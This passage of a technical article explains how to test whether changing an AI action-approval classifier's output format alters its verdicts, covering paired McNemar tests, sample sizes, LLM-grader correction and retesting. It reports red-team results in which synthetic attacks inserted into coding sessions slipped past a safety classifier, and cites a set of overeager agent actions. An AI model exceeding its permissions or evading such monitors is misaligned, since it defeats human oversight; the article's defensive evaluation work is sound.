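OpenAI's published error rates can't show how separating risk from authorisation affected its reviewer's verdicts, because other things may have changed at the same time. A developer can avoid this problem by running the classifier on the same labelled cases with the old and new formats, changing one thing at a time.

### Four versions of each case

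Suppose a developer wants to replace free-text reviews with the three-field object. The approval model judges the force-push, and every other test case, under four conditions:

| Condition | What the prompt requests | Schema enforced? | Where the model reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Reasons, then a last line such as "Risk: high. Decision: deny." | No | Before the last line |
| Format request | The three-field object | No | In `rationale` |
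| Enforced schema | The same object, in the same words | Yes | In `rationale` |
| Reasoning first | Reasons, then the same object | Yes, once the object starts | Before the object |

Comparing free text with the format request measures the effect of asking for JSON, and comparing the format request with the enforced schema measures the effect of constrained decoding. Comparing the enforced schema with reasoning first shows how much free reasoning helps, though less cleanly, because the prompt also has to change. Lee and colleagues used a similar grid in *The Format Tax*, but left out the condition that enforces the format without mentioning it in the prompt, because it produced incoherent output.

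The decoder comparison works only if the developer controls the whole prompt, so it does not work on services such as Anthropic's that add their own format instruction.

The free-text prompt should ask for everything the schema asks for, including the four risk levels, as Fan's prose control did for mathematics. Otherwise the structured versions would include a question that the free-text version lacks. Every condition also needs the same token limit and the same setting for hidden reasoning. Field names and punctuation in JSON use up tokens, so the limit should be high enough that almost no output reaches it.

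All four conditions should run at the same time, because a commercial model can change from week to week. GPT-4o mini's free-text accuracy varied by up to about six points between Fan's batches, so Fan compared only conditions from the same batch.

### Counting the verdicts that changed

Suppose the test set has 200 dangerous requests and 800 harmless ones. These are the verdicts on the dangerous requests:

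| | New format denies | New format approves | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old format denies | 150 | 18 | 168 |
| Old format approves | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

Recall falls from 84% to 78%. McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain the drop. It ignores the 176 requests on which the formats agree and looks only at the 24 verdicts that changed. If the format made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is

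p = 2 × [C(24, 0) + C(24, 1) + … + C(24, 6)] / 2²⁴ = 2 × 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.023,

where C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 24 changes. By the usual 5% standard, the new format catches fewer dangerous requests.

A test that treated the two sets of verdicts as separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.13 and miss the change. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared paired and unpaired tests on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired test typically needed fewer than half as many cases.

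Overall accuracy can completely hide the change. Suppose the old format wrongly blocks 40 of 800 harmless requests and misses 32 of 200 dangerous ones, while the new format wrongly blocks 28 and misses 44. Both formats are right on 928 of the 1,000 requests. If 22 of the false alarms occur only under the old format and 10 only under the new one, each format is right on 28 requests that the other gets wrong, so McNemar's test on all 1,000 requests gives a p-value of 1. The developer should therefore test dangerous and harmless requests separately.

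After strengthening auto mode's classifier, Anthropic reported both new catches and new misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, that would mean 60 new catches and about 18 new misses. The overall miss rate alone would not show the new misses.

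McNemar's test has several versions. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact calculation above for fewer than 25 changes and an approximation for 25 or more. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact version too conservative and prefer the mid-p version, which counts half the probability of the observed split. For a split of 18 to 6, the mid-p value is 0.015.

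The choice between the mid-p and exact tests matters if the developer makes three comparisons in the grid. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, divides the 5% threshold by three, giving 0.017. Only the mid-p result falls below that threshold, so the developer should choose the test before seeing the results.

A p-value also doesn't show how large the loss is. The 95% confidence interval here runs from a loss of about 1 point of recall to about 11. A p-value above 0.05 would not show that the new format was safe, because the test might have been too small to detect a loss. A better rule is to decide in advance on the largest acceptable loss, say two points, and adopt the new format only if the interval excludes any larger loss.

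Some verdicts change between identical runs. These changes cancel out on average, so they don't create a false difference between formats, but they make a real one harder to detect. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. The developer can calculate how often the classifier denied each request under each format, then test whether the average difference between formats is zero. Counting five runs of 200 requests as 1,000 separate requests would make the result look much more certain than it is.

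### How many dangerous cases are enough?

An approval model that catches all 300 dangerous requests in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1%. If the cases are independent, a model with that miss rate would catch all 300 about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate at about 3/n after n cases without a miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for medical studies of more than 30 people in which a suspected side effect never appeared.

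Very low rates are much harder to establish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a safety test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful outputs. That result is 77% as likely at a true harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates.

If a classifier misses none of 50 dangerous cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%. A set that small is even less useful for comparing formats. Even if every changed verdict moves in the same direction, at least six must change before the exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 (2 / 2⁶ = 0.031, whereas five changes give 0.063). In Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions, six new misses would lower recall by 11.5 points. If the formats in the table above were tested on 52 cases, the expected result would be about five new misses and one or two new catches. Those counts give a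 p-value of 0.22 or more, so the test could not distinguish a real six-point loss from chance.

Kotawala gives a standard formula for the number of cases required. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% level, it comes to

N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is the change in recall and d is the share of dangerous cases whose verdict changes. In the example, d is 0.12 and δ is 0.06, so the developer needs about 254 dangerous cases. To detect a loss of two points when 4% of verdicts change, the developer needs about 780.

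If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, finding 254 dangerous requests in ordinary traffic would mean labelling about 254,000 requests. Developers therefore have to collect dangerous cases deliberately. This doesn't by itself distort recall, which is calculated only from dangerous requests, or the false positive rate, which is calculated only from safe ones. But the way developers find the dangerous cases can distort recall. Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

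Synthetic cases are easier to produce, but 300 variations on the force-push provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated requests. Kotawala found a similar problem on a general-knowledge leaderboard. Four of nine comparisons between neighbouring models fell short of the standard for a reliable difference, and that number rose to six after Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

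### When another model grades the results

A developer may want to know how many of the system's denials were justified, but have thousands of denials and no labels. Another model can grade them, though it will make mistakes of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for these with a formula from medical testing:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

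In this example, sensitivity is the share of justified denials that the grader marks as justified, and specificity is the share of unjustified denials that it marks as unjustified. The developer estimates both from a calibration set, a smaller set of denials that people have also labelled.

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it marks 40% of 1,000 denials as justified. The corrected rate is

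(0.40 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 17%.

The raw figure is more than twice as high because most of the denials were unjustified and the grader accepted 30% of those.

The corrected figure is also very uncertain. If the calibration set has 100 justified and 100 unjustified denials, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 29%. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 200 human labels, so having the grader judge more denials would barely narrow the interval. If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen denials and the developer ignored the grader, the margin of error would be only about five points either way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same problem when they tested seven models as judges of chatbots' answers on Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough to improve on using the same number of human labels to evaluate the answers directly, although GPT-4.1 mini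 was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

A grader is more useful when the developer can reuse one calibration set for many tests. The correction still works if justified denials make up half the calibration cases but only a sixth of the real ones, because sensitivity is calculated within one group and specificity within the other. Some other correction methods are biased when the proportions differ.

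However, the grader must make the same kinds of mistakes on both sets, and a change of format could make its mistakes differ. A grader that reads a fluent rationale may accept more bad denials than one that reads only the decision. Lee and colleagues checked for a similar bias in *The Format Tax* by having a judge score LaTeX documents with and without their markup, and the scores barely changed. For an approval model, the developer could show the grader only the request and the decision, or calibrate the grader separately for each format.

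With few human labels, small errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity can also change the correction substantially. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This introduces some bias but lowered the overall error in their experiments, especially when labels were scarce.

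### What to record

A record of the test might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "model_version": "reviewer-2026-11-03",
  "prompt_file": "policy-v7.txt",
  "schema_file": "verdict-v2.json",
  "field_order_in_output": ["rationale", "risk_level", "decision"],
  "decoding_engine": "example-decoder 1.4",
  "temperature": 0,
  "token_limit": 8192,
  "hidden_reasoning": "off",
  "parsing_rule": "strict JSON, no repair",
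  "invalid_output": "deny",
  "runs_per_case": 5
}
```

The developer should record the model version that the service reports, because a general name such as "latest" can start to refer to a different model. They should take the field order from the raw output, since some services rearrange the schema. They should also keep every raw output so others can repeat the scoring without running the model again.

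The test should parse outputs and handle invalid ones the same way the real system does. If that system fails closed, treating invalid outputs as dangerous, the format-request condition may have the highest recall only because it produces the most broken JSON. The developer can check for this by reporting the share of invalid outputs separately for dangerous and harmless requests. Ayyagari stopped the experiment if more than 1% of a run's verdicts were unreadable.

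Ray records validity and correctness separately, along with the share of outputs that are valid but wrong. One test compared two ways of getting small models to write calendar commands. Output matched the schema every time with both, but strict enforcement lowered the share of commands that worked correctly by 43.5 percentage points.

### When to test again

Some changes affect the verdicts, some affect only what a score means, and many affect both:

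| Change | New paired test? | New threshold for scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or reasoning setting | Yes | Yes |
| Field order, names, descriptions or allowed values | Yes | Yes |
| Policy wording or examples in the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Range of the score, or a switch to token probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Decoding software or provider | Yes | Yes, if the scores shift |
| How common or costly dangerous requests are | No | Yes |
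| Code that parses or repairs the output | Rescore the stored outputs | No |

Even a small model update belongs in the first row. When Ayyagari had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, rank the same ten chatbots on the same answers, the two models put about 5 of the 45 pairs in opposite orders.

The classifier can also change when the developer changes nothing, as with the 30-point drop in Fan's later runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the long schema. Rerunning a fixed set of 100 cases every week would reveal a drop that large, but not one of a few points. The reruns have to use the production schema, because a free-text test would have missed Fan's drop.
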